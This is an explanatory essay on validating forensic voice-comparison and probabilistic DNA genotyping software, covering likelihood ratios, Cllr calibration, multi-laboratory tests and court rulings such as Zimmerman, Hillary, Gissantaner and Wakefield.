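Speaker recognition is much less accurate on short recordings. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) reviews an earlier experiment by van Dijk and colleagues that measured a system's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The rate was 7% with 20 seconds from each recording and 23% with five seconds. Newer systems perform better on short recordings, but the owner has only four seconds of shouting.

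A tester can allow for the speakers' language and accent by choosing the right relevant population, but voice cloning changes the hypothesis itself. Suppose the partner says that somebody used software to imitate him. The usual test pairs a man's voice with other men's natural voices, and it gives no information about imitations designed to sound like him. If the program prints "match" for 90% of genuine calls and 80% of cloned ones, the likelihood ratio for the partner against a clone of the partner is

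0.90 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.1.

The match is then almost no help in deciding between a real voice and a clone. The owner would need either a separate test on clones made with several products and played through a phone line, or other evidence such as the phone company's records. The test results may not apply to newer cloning software.

### Scoring a tool that reports likelihood ratios

An error rate treats a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 2,000 as the same answer. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, charges each ratio according to how far it would mislead someone:

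Cllr = ½ [mean over same-speaker pairs of log₂(1 + 1/LR) + mean over different-speaker pairs of log₂(1 + LR)]

Here LR is the ratio that the program reports for a pair. For a same-speaker pair, a large ratio costs almost nothing and a ratio below 1 costs a lot. For a different-speaker pair it is the other way round. Take a test with three pairs of each kind:

| Pair | Likelihood ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|
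| Same speaker | 100 | 0.014 |
| Same speaker | 20 | 0.070 |
| Same speaker | 0.5 | 1.585 |
| Different speakers | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Different speakers | 0.1 | 0.138 |
| Different speakers | 5 | 2.585 |

The mean cost is 0.557 for the same-speaker pairs and 0.912 for the different-speaker pairs, so Cllr, the average of the two, is about 0.73. The two likelihood ratios that favor the wrong hypothesis account for about 95% of it.

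A tool that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 gets a penalty of log₂ 2 = 1 for every pair, so its Cllr is exactly 1. It is harmless but useless, because multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them. By comparison, the earlier program, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, would have a Cllr of about 0.38 if it reported the correct ratio of 18 for each match and 0.105 for each non-match.

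A tool can also rank every pair correctly and still give badly misleading ratios. Suppose it gives three same-speaker pairs ratios of 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000, and three different-speaker pairs 500, 200 and 100. A threshold of 700 would separate the two groups. But the ratios for the different-speaker pairs mean that the similarity between the voices is at least 100 times more likely if they belong to one person than if they belong to two, and the tool's Cllr is 3.9. Dividing all six ratios by 700 leaves the ranking unchanged and cuts Cllr to 0.40. Calibration makes this kind of correction, but the tester has to work out its size using other speakers.

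### The 2021 consensus

Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist at Aston University in Birmingham, and his co-authors set out to describe what voice-comparison specialists accept as proper validation. The Netherlands Forensic Institute hosted a two-day meeting in 2019. The organisers invited 21 people, and 12 took part. The participants then revised the text for most of a year. Their recommendations have no official force and cover only systems that report numerical likelihood ratios. A lawyer in a *Frye* state could cite the document as evidence of general acceptance, but the other side could fairly reply that the organisers chose whom to invite.

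Each test pair should contain one recording that matches the conditions of the questioned recording and one that matches those of the known recording. For the shop owner, this means pairing a shouted phone call with a calm voicemail. Pairing two calm recordings or two shouted ones would leave out the difference that makes his case hard.

No speaker in the test may appear in the training or calibration data. If there are few volunteers, the tester can reuse the data through cross-validation. To test a pair of recordings from speaker A, he removes every pair that includes A, calibrates the system on the rest, and then calculates the likelihood ratio for the test pair. If the recordings come from speakers A and B, he removes every pair that includes either of them. He repeats this process for every pair.

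The practitioner chooses the relevant population, and that choice can greatly change the likelihood ratio. Suppose the program would match the call with 90% of the caller's own voicemails, 0.5% of those from men across the country and 10% of those from men with the partner's accent. The likelihood ratio is 180 if the relevant population is men across the country and 9 if it is men with that accent. If the police or the owner had already used the accent to narrow the list of suspects, using the ratio of 180 would count the accent twice.

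Morrison and colleagues want the practitioner to tell the court which population he adopted, so that the judge can decide whether it fits the case. They also admit that deciding whether the test data are close enough to the case is a subjective judgment. He should say so and give his reasons, along with any measurements of the mismatch, such as noise levels and seconds of speech. In their view, keeping such judgments to the earliest steps greatly reduces the risk of bias. This safeguard works less well for a shop owner who has already seen "match" on his screen. It would be safer for the judge or both parties to settle the population before anyone collects recordings.

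If the practitioner can't find or make suitable data, he should stop without running the comparison. He should also stop if the test shows poor calibration.

The consensus is surprisingly lenient about what counts as good enough. The only Cllr threshold it supports is 1, because any well-calibrated system below that gives some information. Three independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 3 have a combined ratio of 27, so it would be a mistake to throw each one out for being weak.

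The argument is sound for a well-calibrated system, but a poorly calibrated one can also pass the threshold. Suppose the program with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate reports a likelihood ratio of 40,000 for every match, when the right figure is 18. A juror who believed it would overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of more than 2,000. The program's Cllr is still only 0.62, because false matches are rare in the test and their large penalties are averaged with many small ones.

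Morrison and colleagues warn that a value below 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration, and recommend also looking at a Tippett plot, which shows every ratio from the test, with one curve for same-speaker pairs and another for different-speaker pairs. The fault would be obvious in this plot, because one in 20 different-speaker pairs reaches a ratio of 40,000. If the program's ratios were correct, no more than one in 40,000 would.

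The plot also provides a check on the result in the case. If the test produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, and the disputed pair came out at 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect a mistake, perhaps test data from the wrong population. A proponent shouldn't claim a ratio far above any the program produced when the answers were known. This may be the most useful rule in the document for a judge, who can apply it without using statistics.

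### One case, ten systems

*Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) describes forensic_eval_01, in which laboratories tested their systems under the conditions of one real case. All the speakers were Australian men. The questioned recordings lasted 46 seconds and imitated a landline call with people talking in the background. The known recordings lasted 126 seconds and imitated an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. The test set contained recordings of 61 speakers, which formed 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs. The laboratories received separate recordings for training.

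These are six of the ten systems:

| System | Cllr | Cllr after ideal recalibration | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | 0.593 | 0.396 | 12.6% |
| Microsoft toolbox (newer design) | 0.449 | 0.301 | 8.5% |
| Batvox 4.1 | 0.365 | 0.317 | 9.6% |
| Nuance 11.1 | 0.255 | 0.124 | 3.1% |
| VOCALISE 2019A | 0.246 | 0.189 | 5.3% |
| Phonexia BETA4 | 0.208 | 0.098 | 2.2% |

The middle column shows how well each system would have done if someone had recalibrated it using the correct answers, so it measures only how well the system ranks pairs. Nuance 11.1 ranked pairs better than VOCALISE 2019A and had a lower equal error rate, but its likelihood ratios were less well calibrated and its overall Cllr was slightly worse. Poor calibration also accounted for more than half of Phonexia's Cllr. Morrison and Enzinger attribute the poor calibration of Phonexia and Batvox 3.1 to the way those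 systems adjusted their scores.

The Microsoft toolbox is free and open source, and its testers trained it only on recordings that matched the case. It performed better than Batvox 3.1, a commercial forensic product, but worse than every newer commercial product tested. Weber, Enzinger and colleagues later ran an open-code system, E3FS3, on the same data (*Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, 2022). E3FS3's Cllr was 0.21, about the same as the best commercial result.

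All ten figures probably make the systems look slightly better than they are, because each comes from a system's best or nearly best variant, which the testers could identify only after running the test. The thousands of pairs also come from only 61 men. Morrison and Enzinger caution that the systems might rank differently under other conditions, and they expected developers to replace even the newest ones soon. The table is therefore a poor guide to the products a laboratory might use in 2026. Anyone can request the recordings and run a current system on them, but a good result on long calls from Australian men would not show that the system works on the shop owner's short, angry call.

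### An adapted system against an accredited one

The evaluation somewhat supports the idea that a party could build a tool that works better for its own case than a general product. Systems that testers had adjusted with recordings matching the case conditions generally outperformed systems trained only on other speech, and adding more of those recordings improved the results. Except in the oldest design, the best approach was to train a system on a large general collection and then adapt it to the case conditions. Training only on the matching recordings did worse because there were too few of them.

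Suppose the partner hires an accredited laboratory whose software has done well on long, calm interviews, and the owner's expert adapts an open-code system to short, shouted calls. If the expert's system gets a Cllr of 0.5 in a test on new speakers, and the laboratory has no results for shouting, the judge knows more about how the homemade system performs on such calls, even though the laboratory is accredited.

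Adapting a system also involves many more choices, and in this example an interested party pays for all of them. Morrison and colleagues accept validation for a single case, but also validation in advance, under conditions that a laboratory expects to meet often. When a laboratory tests in advance, it has the advantage that nobody yet knows which result will help the client. It could also estimate performance from tests under similar conditions, for example by using results for 10-second and 20-second calls to judge a 15-second call. Using those results to judge a four-second call would be much riskier.

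Suitable data may be very hard to find. If the caller spoke a language with few speakers nearby, the owner might not find 60 men willing to shout into a phone, and under the consensus his expert would have to abandon the analysis. This rule most disadvantages people whose language or accent few researchers have recorded. But calibrating the system with data from another population would not help them, because nobody would know how wrong the ratio was.

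Some experts argue that methods other than statistical systems can pass validation. In *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison* (2023), Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes consider a method in which a trained phonetician listens to the recordings and measures features of the speech. They suggest testing the phonetician's competence. Morrison objected, and in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) they accused him of recognising only one way to show validity and said this contradicted other work, including the 2021 consensus.

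They have a point, since the consensus covers only systems with numerical output, and PCAST was also willing to validate human examiners by testing them. A phonetician could take the same test as a program, using the same shouted calls. But the result would apply only to that phonetician, and passing a test on easy recordings would not show competence with hard ones.

### Whether jurors could do as well by ear

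Courts have often assumed that people can compare two voices without software. Basu and colleagues describe *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), in which a federal judge in Puerto Rico excluded a defendant's voice expert because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to listen for itself. In *R v Flynn* (2008), which they also describe, voice experts had found the recordings too poor to compare. The Court of Appeal for England and Wales held that police officers should not have testified to recognising the voices, but still thought that jurors could make their own comparison.

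Basu and colleagues tested this assumption with 61 pairs of recordings from forensic_eval_01, cut to about 15 seconds each. They recruited 169 listeners online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to stand in for judges. There were 53 Australians, 61 North Americans and 55 Spanish speakers. For each pair, the listeners entered a number for how much more likely the voices' properties were if one man had spoken than if two had, or the reverse. E3FS3 processed the same pairs.

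The shorter clips raised the system's Cllr from 0.21 to 0.42, which was still better than the best listener's 0.51. More than half of the Australians and North Americans, and three-quarters of the Spanish speakers, scored 1 or higher, so a court would have done at least as well by ignoring those listeners. Most of the Australians had also overestimated how many pairs they would get right.

In a second experiment, 57 other North Americans saw the system's likelihood ratio for each pair before answering. They did much better than listeners who hadn't seen it, but none had a lower Cllr than the system. The best listener scored 0.43 by staying close to the system's figures. Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely on a validated system alone and not add their own listening.

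The comparison favoured the system in one respect, because the researchers had calibrated it for these conditions and the listeners had no training. A reviewer suggested calibrating the listeners' answers too. The researchers replied that no one calibrates a judge's answers, which is fair given the question they were studying. Morrison, one of the researchers, declared an interest as director of a forensic consultancy.

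Juries did better than individuals in a follow-up by Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024), *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*. The researchers asked 23 groups of five to 12 Australians to agree on an answer for each of 12 pairs. The system had a lower Cllr than 18 of the groups, but fewer outright errors than only about half of them. The researchers had chosen pairs spread evenly across the system's earlier results, so pairs it had found hard were overrepresented. Its Cllr on these pairs was 0.60, whereas a random selection of pairs would typically have given about 0.41. With only 12 pairs, neither result is precise.

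These experiments are good evidence that a well-calibrated system can help a court. They don't support the shop owner's program, which nobody has calibrated or tested and might do worse than the average listener. They also used strangers' voices, so they don't show how well someone who has worked with the partner for years could recognise his voice.

A lawyer may still ask why the judge can't just listen. In the Ontario case *R v Dunstan* (2018), Morrison presented a likelihood ratio with results from tests under the conditions of the case. The cross-examiner asked him this question, relying on a study more than ten years old.

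### Angleton, Ahmed and Zimmerman

Before automatic systems, examiners compared voices by ear and by looking at spectrograms, which show the sound energy at each frequency over time.

In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal court in Texas applied *Daubert* and excluded testimony based on aural-spectrographic voice comparison. The expert, Stephen Cain, had two degrees in forensic science and had trained for two years under Oscar Tosi, a leading researcher on the method. An examiner using it combined what he heard in the recordings with what he saw in their spectrograms, then chose one of seven conclusions ranging from identification to elimination, with inconclusive in between. Such a conclusion would need the black-box testing that PCAST wanted for subjective methods.

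In *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a federal court in New York held a *Daubert* hearing on newer methods of voice comparison. Morrison and Thompson analyse the evidence from that hearing in detail as part of their advice to judges on validation and on keeping irrelevant case information from the examiner.

The shop owner's problem most resembles the one in *Florida v. Zimmerman* (2013). George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer, shot and killed an unarmed teenager, Trayvon Martin, and said it was self-defence. A neighbour's emergency call picked up someone screaming just before the shot. Prosecutors wanted to show that the screams were Martin's, and offered two experts originally hired by newspapers. Tom Owen ruled out Zimmerman, and Alan Reich concluded that the voice was Martin's.

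Owen used a commercial program called Easy Voice, which rejected his seven seconds of screams as too short. He ran the same seven seconds twice to make the sample long enough, which added no information about the voice. He also changed the pitch of the recording he compared it with. He could have tested the same procedure on screams from known people and counted the mistakes, but the judge found no evidence that anyone had tested either expert's technique and found it reliable.

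The judge's order also says that Owen marketed Easy Voice and had a small financial interest in it. According to *Zimmerman Prosecution’s Voice Expert admits* (2013), a post on the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection, he said under cross-examination that he received "a small percentage of what they make after expenses". That interest is a reason to want independent test results, though the looped recording would have been just as bad without it.

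Four defence experts testified that the comparison was impossible. One, from the FBI, found less than three seconds of usable sound. Another, George Doddington, had designed a test in which software made many more errors on ten-second recordings than on 90-second ones. Peter French, a British phonetician, said that extreme stress changes a voice unpredictably and no laboratory can reproduce it.

Judge Debra Nelson excluded both experts under *Frye*, the Florida public radio station WUSF (2013) reported. Legal Insurrection's *Zimmerman Trial* (2013) quotes her reasoning at length. She accepted that specialists had long used listening and spectral analysis, but held that applying them to these screams was new. She also excluded Reich's testimony about words that no other witness could hear. He had written one report for a newspaper and another for the state, and he didn't explain the significant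 differences between them.

She applied the idea behind the 2021 consensus eight years early when she asked whether a familiar method worked on this particular recording. The shop owner's call is less extreme, because the caller was shouting words. His volunteers can shout too, but they will be acting, and the partner can argue that real anger changes a voice differently. If the owner can't answer that with data, his expert should decline to analyze the call, as French testified he would have done if the police had sent him the Zimmerman recordings.

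Judge Nelson let both sides play the call and ask people who knew Zimmerman or Martin whose voice it was. Martin's father had at first told the police that the voice was not his son's.

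## DNA mixture software: when validation carries over to a new case

With DNA evidence, courts have also had to decide whether a familiar method works on a particular sample, and they have much more test data to go on. Dozens of published tests cover two widely used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele. But a crime scene swab may hold less DNA, or DNA from more people, than the samples in those tests.

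### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Forensic DNA tests examine places on the genome, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and each variant is called an allele. A person normally has two alleles at a locus, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and a machine plots the copies as peaks. A peak's position shows which allele it is, and its height shows roughly how much of that allele was in the sample.

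More than two peaks at a locus suggest that more than one person left DNA. The peaks are harder to read when someone left only a few cells. An allele may fail to copy and leave no peak (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add one (drop-in). Copying also makes small false peaks, called stutter, next to real ones, and these can look just like the alleles of someone who left little DNA.

Probabilistic genotyping software assigns probabilities to these possibilities. The analyst usually has to tell the program how many people contributed, then gives it two hypotheses to compare, such as that the DNA came from the victim and the suspect, or that it came from the victim and an unknown, unrelated person. At each locus, the program calculates how probable the peaks are under each hypothesis and divides the first figure by the second.

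Suppose a locus has peaks for alleles 12, 14 and 16. The victim, who left plenty of DNA, has 12 and 14. In the relevant population, 10% of alleles at this locus are 12s, 20% are 14s and 10% are 16s. The analyst assumes one other contributor, whose alleles each have a 20% chance of dropping out, and no drop-in. If the suspect has 14 and 16, these peaks will appear unless his 16 drops out, so their probability is 0.80. For an unknown person, the program adds up every pair of alleles that could explain the peak at 16:

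| Unknown person's alleles | Share of population | Chance of these peaks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0096 |
| 16 and either 12 or 14 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.0480 |
| 16 and any other allele | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.0192 |

The products add up to 0.0768, so the likelihood ratio at this locus is

0.80 ÷ 0.0768 ≈ 10.4.

People inherit the alleles at different loci more or less independently, so the program multiplies the loci's ratios together. Fifteen loci with a ratio of 10.4 each would give nearly two quadrillion. Errors multiply too, so if every ratio were 50% too high, the result would be about 440 times too high.

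Suppose the suspect has 16 and 18 instead. If he contributed, his 18 must have dropped out, which makes the peaks less probable (0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16) and cuts the ratio to 2.1. If the analyst had put the chance of drop-out at 2% instead of 20%, the ratio would be 0.28, and the same peaks would be evidence that he did not contribute. The right chance of drop-out depends partly on how the laboratory copies and measures DNA.

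Simpler programs use only whether each peak is present, as in this example. STRmix and TrueAllele also use the heights of the peaks. They search through a huge number of possible combinations of people's alleles and give more weight to those that fit the heights well.

### Testing a ratio that has no correct value

A laboratory can mix DNA from volunteers and check what likelihood ratios the program reports for people who contributed and people who did not. But as with voices, it has no correct ratio to compare the results with. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes likelihood ratios as "assigned and not measured" and concludes that no sample has a single true ratio.

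Testers can still look for patterns. Known contributors should get high ratios that shrink towards 1 as their share of the DNA falls, and non-contributors should get ratios below 1. Testers can also check calibration. If the ratios are right, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should reach a ratio of 1,000. This check is easier with DNA than with voices, because a computer can compare one mixture with thousands of stored or simulated DNA profiles. But it becomes impractical for the enormous ratios juries often hear. STRmix's lead developer John Buckleton and others have noted that checking a ratio of a billion takes more than a billion non-contributors, or a statistical shortcut that concentrates on the profiles most likely to get high ratios.

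Comparing a mixture with random strangers is also an easy test, because few of them share many alleles with its contributors. NIST once gave laboratories a mock case in which a non-contributor's alleles overlapped heavily with those in the mixture. Buckleton and colleagues later called the case "over engineered" and argued that including this person should count as a coincidental match, not a false inclusion. That may be a fair description of what the software did, but an innocent suspect would face the same incriminating result under either label.

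### The developer's tests and the laboratory's own

Developmental validation is the testing that shows a program's method can work, and the developer usually does much of it. Internal validation is the testing each laboratory does with its own equipment, chemistry and staff before using the program in cases. Both are needed because the developer can't know how often alleles drop out in someone else's laboratory, and a laboratory may test too few samples to discover a rare fault in the program.

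Judge Felix Catena's ruling in *People v. Hillary* (2016) depended on this distinction. Oral Nicholas Hillary was accused of strangling a 12-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. The State Police laboratory found a mixture of DNA under the boy's fingernails but could neither include nor exclude Hillary as a contributor. The laboratory sent the data to TrueAllele's developer, whose results were inconclusive. The prosecution then turned to Buckleton, whose New Zealand institute ran the data through STRmix.

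Catena found that STRmix had passed developmental validation and was generally accepted, which satisfied *Frye*. New York judges then ask whether the experts applied the accepted technique properly in the case, and he excluded the results at this step because the State Police laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own samples. The New Zealand institute had done an internal validation, but only on data from its own laboratory.

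STRmix needs six settings specific to the laboratory that produced the data. Buckleton had to assemble them from other sources. He told the court that this was the "next best practice" and that he was relying on the program's "forgiveness" of small inaccuracies. For example, he set the drop-in rate at zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. STRmix's account of the case, *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, defends the settings as reasonable because they came from American laboratories that used the same DNA kit under the same conditions. It also puts the mixture at about 100 to 1, with the boy as the main contributor.

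The borrowed settings may have been good enough, but nobody had checked by running STRmix on known 100-to-1 mixtures from that laboratory. Drop-out and drop-in matter most for a contributor this weak. When prosecutors asked Catena to reconsider in September, he refused, noting that the lack of internal validation was still undisputed.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different view of a similar arrangement in *United States v. Anderson* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Bove. The Pennsylvania State Police laboratory had processed DNA from a gun, and Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, had analysed the data. Hunter Anderson argued that nobody had shown that the laboratory met the standards for such software or was calibrated to use it. The court answered that the laboratory had done only the ordinary chemistry, which Anderson had not challenged, and no probabilistic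 genotyping.

That answer leaves the scientific question open, because the chemistry determines how often alleles drop out and how much the peaks vary. Anderson struggled because he had no evidence of a mismatch between the laboratory's data and the program's assumptions, whereas in *Hillary* the developer himself had testified about the missing tests. New York's forensic commission had also never approved the State Police laboratory's use of STRmix.

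### PCAST's limits and the gun in the chest

In 2016 PCAST found enough published evidence to support these programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor had supplied at least 20% of the DNA and there was enough DNA for the method. PCAST set these limits because too few people had tested the programs beyond them, not because it had found that the programs failed there.

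STRmix's developers replied with a peer-reviewed compilation of internal validations from 31 laboratories, which included contributors with much smaller shares of the DNA. This was the right kind of reply because it added tests with known answers instead of appealing to experience. The results were strong evidence that the program can work outside PCAST's limits, but they could not establish how well it works in a laboratory that has not tested such samples.

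The dispute reached an appeals court in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), with Judge Sutton writing the opinion. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The Michigan State Police laboratory concluded that the DNA on the pistol came from three people, and STRmix calculated that they had contributed 68%, 25% and 7%. Gissantaner matched the smallest contributor, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. That contributor's share was well below PCAST's 20% minimum and amounted to about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), or the DNA of eight or nine cells.

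Duke Law (2020) reported that the trial judge excluded the result mainly because the laboratory had not properly validated STRmix for samples this complex. The Sixth Circuit reversed, citing the compilation from 31 laboratories, Michigan's tests, and the FBI's validation, which had covered smaller shares and amounts of DNA. It also noted that Gissantaner had offered no study showing that STRmix was unreliable at low levels.

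The trial judge had complained that Michigan's summary mentioned no samples like this one, and that the laboratory's extra data listed such samples without their likelihood ratios or false positive rates. Sutton treated these as problems of presentation that the defence could raise in cross-examination. He added that the judge should have accepted the government's offer of more data.

Listing a test without its result doesn't show that the program passed it, so leaving out the results was a substantive flaw. Asking the government for the figures would have been better than excluding the evidence or leaving the jury to guess. The decision is still defensible because of the results from other laboratories, but it would have been wrong if Michigan's list had been the only evidence.

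Sutton cited a study of error rates that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix excluded 99.1% of them, so it wrongly favoured including about 2,700, mostly with low ratios. That result is reassuring about a ratio of 49 million but can't confirm it. Even if none of the 300,000 had reached 49 million, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors would be about 1 in 100,000, and higher if many of the comparisons used the same mixtures. In *Anderson*, the government's expert estimated an error rate of one in 146 trillion for a ratio of 11.5 trillion. That figure has to come from a model, because nobody can have counted errors on that scale.

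Sutton also found it puzzling that the trial judge trusted STRmix's estimate of the contributor's share, 7%, but not its identification of Gissantaner. These are different tasks, because the peaks may be clear enough to show that somebody left very little DNA but too incomplete to show who it was. Sutton was more persuasive when he said that the small amount might help Gissantaner at trial. A few of Gissantaner's cells could have reached the gun through his roommate, and a likelihood ratio for whose DNA is on an object can't show how it got there.

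### When a result is extrapolation

A result is an extrapolation if the sample is more difficult than every test sample in some way that affects accuracy, or if it combines difficulties that nobody has tested together. For DNA these include the number of people, the amount each left, their shares, how far the DNA has degraded and how many alleles they have in common. The laboratory in *Gissantaner* relied on four samples with weak contributors:

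| Sample | Contributor's share | Contributor's amount |
|---|---|---|
| The gun | 7% | 49 picograms |
| Known mixture | 4% | Not given in the opinion |
| Another known mixture | Not given in the opinion | 26 picograms |
| Known mixture in the extra data | 3.2% | 32 picograms |
| Sample from a closed case | 4% | 10 picograms |

The first two tests do not show that the laboratory's validation covered the sample from the gun, because a contributor with 4% of a large sample may have left plenty of DNA, and one who left 26 picograms may have supplied half of a tiny sample. The mixture at 3.2% and 32 picograms is much better evidence because its minor contributor left both a smaller share and a smaller amount of DNA than the one in the gun sample. The sample from a closed case is weaker evidence because a verdict can be wrong about who touched an object.

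Butler and colleagues agree that good results on harder samples can justify confidence in an easier one, if the laboratory has tested many harder samples. One mixture at 3.2% is not enough, because a program can pass a single test by luck.

In a 2024 comparison of eight laboratories, which Butler and colleagues discuss, differences in settings and equipment hardly affected the results once a contributor had left about 100 to 150 picograms of DNA. The contributor to the DNA on the gun had left less than half of that. Agreement between laboratories doesn't prove that their results are right, but below this level a laboratory can't assume that someone else's validation applies to its own work.

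Well-designed software also gives some protection against extrapolation. Its likelihood ratios should move towards 1 as the sample contains less information, so a very poor sample should produce a weak result instead of a confident wrong one. The tester has to check this, because it depends on the program's assumptions about drop-out and stutter. The shop owner's program has no such protection if it prints a percentage for every pair of recordings. Testing it on noisy 20-second calls and on clear four-second calls also doesn't validate it for noisy four-second calls.

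### One sample, two very different answers

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same item. According to a letter from TrueAllele's side, *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (2024), the defendant was accused of possessing drugs in California and had asked for DNA tests on two drug packages. Both programs favoured the hypothesis that he had not contributed to the mixture, but STRmix gave a ratio of only 24 for it, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

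TrueAllele's lowest figure is 50,000 times the STRmix figure. Both results favor the conclusion that he did not contribute to the mixture, but the difference could change a verdict. Suppose the other evidence put the odds that he contributed at 100 to 1. The STRmix result would lower those odds to about 4 to 1, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would make the odds about 12,000 to 1 that he did not contribute.

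Thompson concluded that such analysis rests on "a lattice of contestable assumptions", and called for tests on known samples that closely resemble the evidence. He also criticised how reports and testimony routinely present both programs' results.

Both programs' developers attributed the difference in results to the inputs. In *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case*, Cybergenetics, which develops TrueAllele, wrote that its program examines all the peaks, whereas STRmix uses only those above a certain height. Cybergenetics also reported that STRmix's results became more exclusionary when it received more of the peak data. STRmix's developers, Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), wrote in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* that the two programs' outputs become more similar when their inputs do.

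This explanation of the gap is convincing, but it doesn't remove the problem for a court. A laboratory's height threshold is part of its method, so a defendant whose case goes to a laboratory that uses STRmix gets an answer that depends on that threshold. A laboratory could find out which answer deserves more trust by making mixtures like the one on the drug packages, running both programs on them and checking how well each program is calibrated.

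Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Greenspoon and colleagues made 152 comparisons of likelihood ratios from STRmix and TrueAllele, using mock case samples. The two ratios were within a factor of 100 in 52% of the comparisons and differed by a factor of at least 10,000 in 26%. Most of the large differences would not have changed the conclusion about a person, but the differences in 14 of the 152 comparisons could have. In one four-person mixture, where the DNA from the person who contributed least was degraded, STRmix's ratio favoured inclusion by more than a million to one and TrueAllele's favoured exclusion by more than ten million to one. Greenspoon and colleagues traced this disagreement to how the programs treat missing alleles and stutter.

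Results also depend on who runs the software. In a commercial proficiency test on a four-person mixture with missing alleles, participants assumed three to five contributors. Their likelihood ratios ranged from 100 to 10²⁸, and seven of their answers wrongly excluded a true contributor.

### The NIST review

When NIST published a draft of its review in 2021, it announced that there was too little public data for an independent assessment of how reliable these methods were. The final version, published in December 2024, is still critical of the public data. By then the review team, Butler and colleagues, had collected 72 published articles on the software, 20 summaries of internal validations and 20 studies comparing laboratories. Many of these lacked details an outsider would need, such as the likelihood ratio for each sample or how many alleles the contributors shared. They also found no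 public document that clearly linked a laboratory's validation data to the rules it follows in casework.

Several laboratories replied that auditors had already reviewed their studies, and invited the NIST team to inspect them privately. The team declined because the public still couldn't check the data and would have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. The audits are also limited, because an auditor records whether the laboratory did each required type of study but has no procedure for judging how well the program performed.

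The final version differs most from the draft on whether an overall verdict is possible. Butler and colleagues now say it isn't feasible even with better data, largely because there is no true likelihood ratio to compare results with. That reason is weaker than it looks, since they also recommend checking calibration across many known samples. A better reason they give is that an average over easy and hard samples is a poor guide to one hard sample. They call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, but want its use in each case supported by validation data from samples of similar complexity.

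Both sides can therefore quote the review. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit relied on the draft when it held that admitting STRmix results without a *Daubert* hearing was not harmless error. Bove gave that decision little weight in *Anderson*, partly because the final version had dropped a remark about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. He acknowledged that the final version kept the complaint about public data, but said that outside review had never been decisive under *Daubert*. A judge who reads the final version as a general endorsement ignores its main recommendation, to look at tests that resemble the case.

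### Wakefield and the interested developer

In *People v Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court considered how far a developer's own studies can establish general acceptance. The State Police laboratory could use only four of 15 loci in the DNA from the back of a strangled man's shirt collar, and calculated a statistic of 1 in 1,088. The TrueAllele software, which also used the fainter peaks, calculated that the mixture was 170 quintillion times more probable if John Wakefield had contributed than if an unrelated Black person had.

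Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution at the *Frye* hearing. He had helped with most of the about 25 validation studies of TrueAllele. Wakefield argued that the software had too little independent validation to be generally accepted. In an earlier DNA case, a judge of the same court had warned about the "pitfalls of self-validation by a small group".

The majority called the concern legitimate but upheld the trial judge's finding of general acceptance. Laboratories had independently done four studies, two of them by the State Police on mixtures of up to four people. Journals had published several of the others and required Perlin to disclose his interest. The state's forensic commission had approved the program, and NIST had used it to check one of its reference materials. Wakefield had called no expert at the hearing. DiFiore noted that Wakefield had not aimed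 his challenge at complex mixtures, and that most of the samples in his case were simple ones with the victim as a known contributor.

Judge Rivera thought admitting the evidence had been an error. She pointed out that Perlin had conducted or taken part in all nine studies in evidence, and that neither the defence nor independent experts could examine the program's code. She voted to uphold the conviction only because the other evidence against Wakefield was overwhelming.

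The majority was right to give a developer's studies some weight. Perlin's stake in the result did not change whose DNA was in the test samples, and the State Police staff who tested the program were not selling it. But a developer can still choose which mixtures to test and which results to publish, so four independent studies should carry more weight than 20 done with the developer's help. Rivera's objection would have been even stronger if the samples in the case had been difficult, because a court would then need to know who had tested the program on difficult samples.

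Federal courts have been less worried about the developer's role. In *Anderson*, the government presented 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. Bove considered this a matter for cross-examination, since anonymous scientists had reviewed the papers. Sutton had taken the same view in *Gissantaner*, and asked how many COVID-19 vaccines had come from non-profit work. The vaccine comparison better supports the critics, because vaccine companies had to fix their trial plans in advance and submit detailed data to regulators, whereas a journal's reviewers normally see only what the developer chose to write up.

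*Anderson* also included better evidence to address the worry about self-interest. Cybergenetics had run the disputed sample through five programs from unaffiliated developers, and all five gave likelihood ratios similar to TrueAllele's. The company ran the programs itself, but the defence could have repeated the comparison.

### What a program with one user lacks

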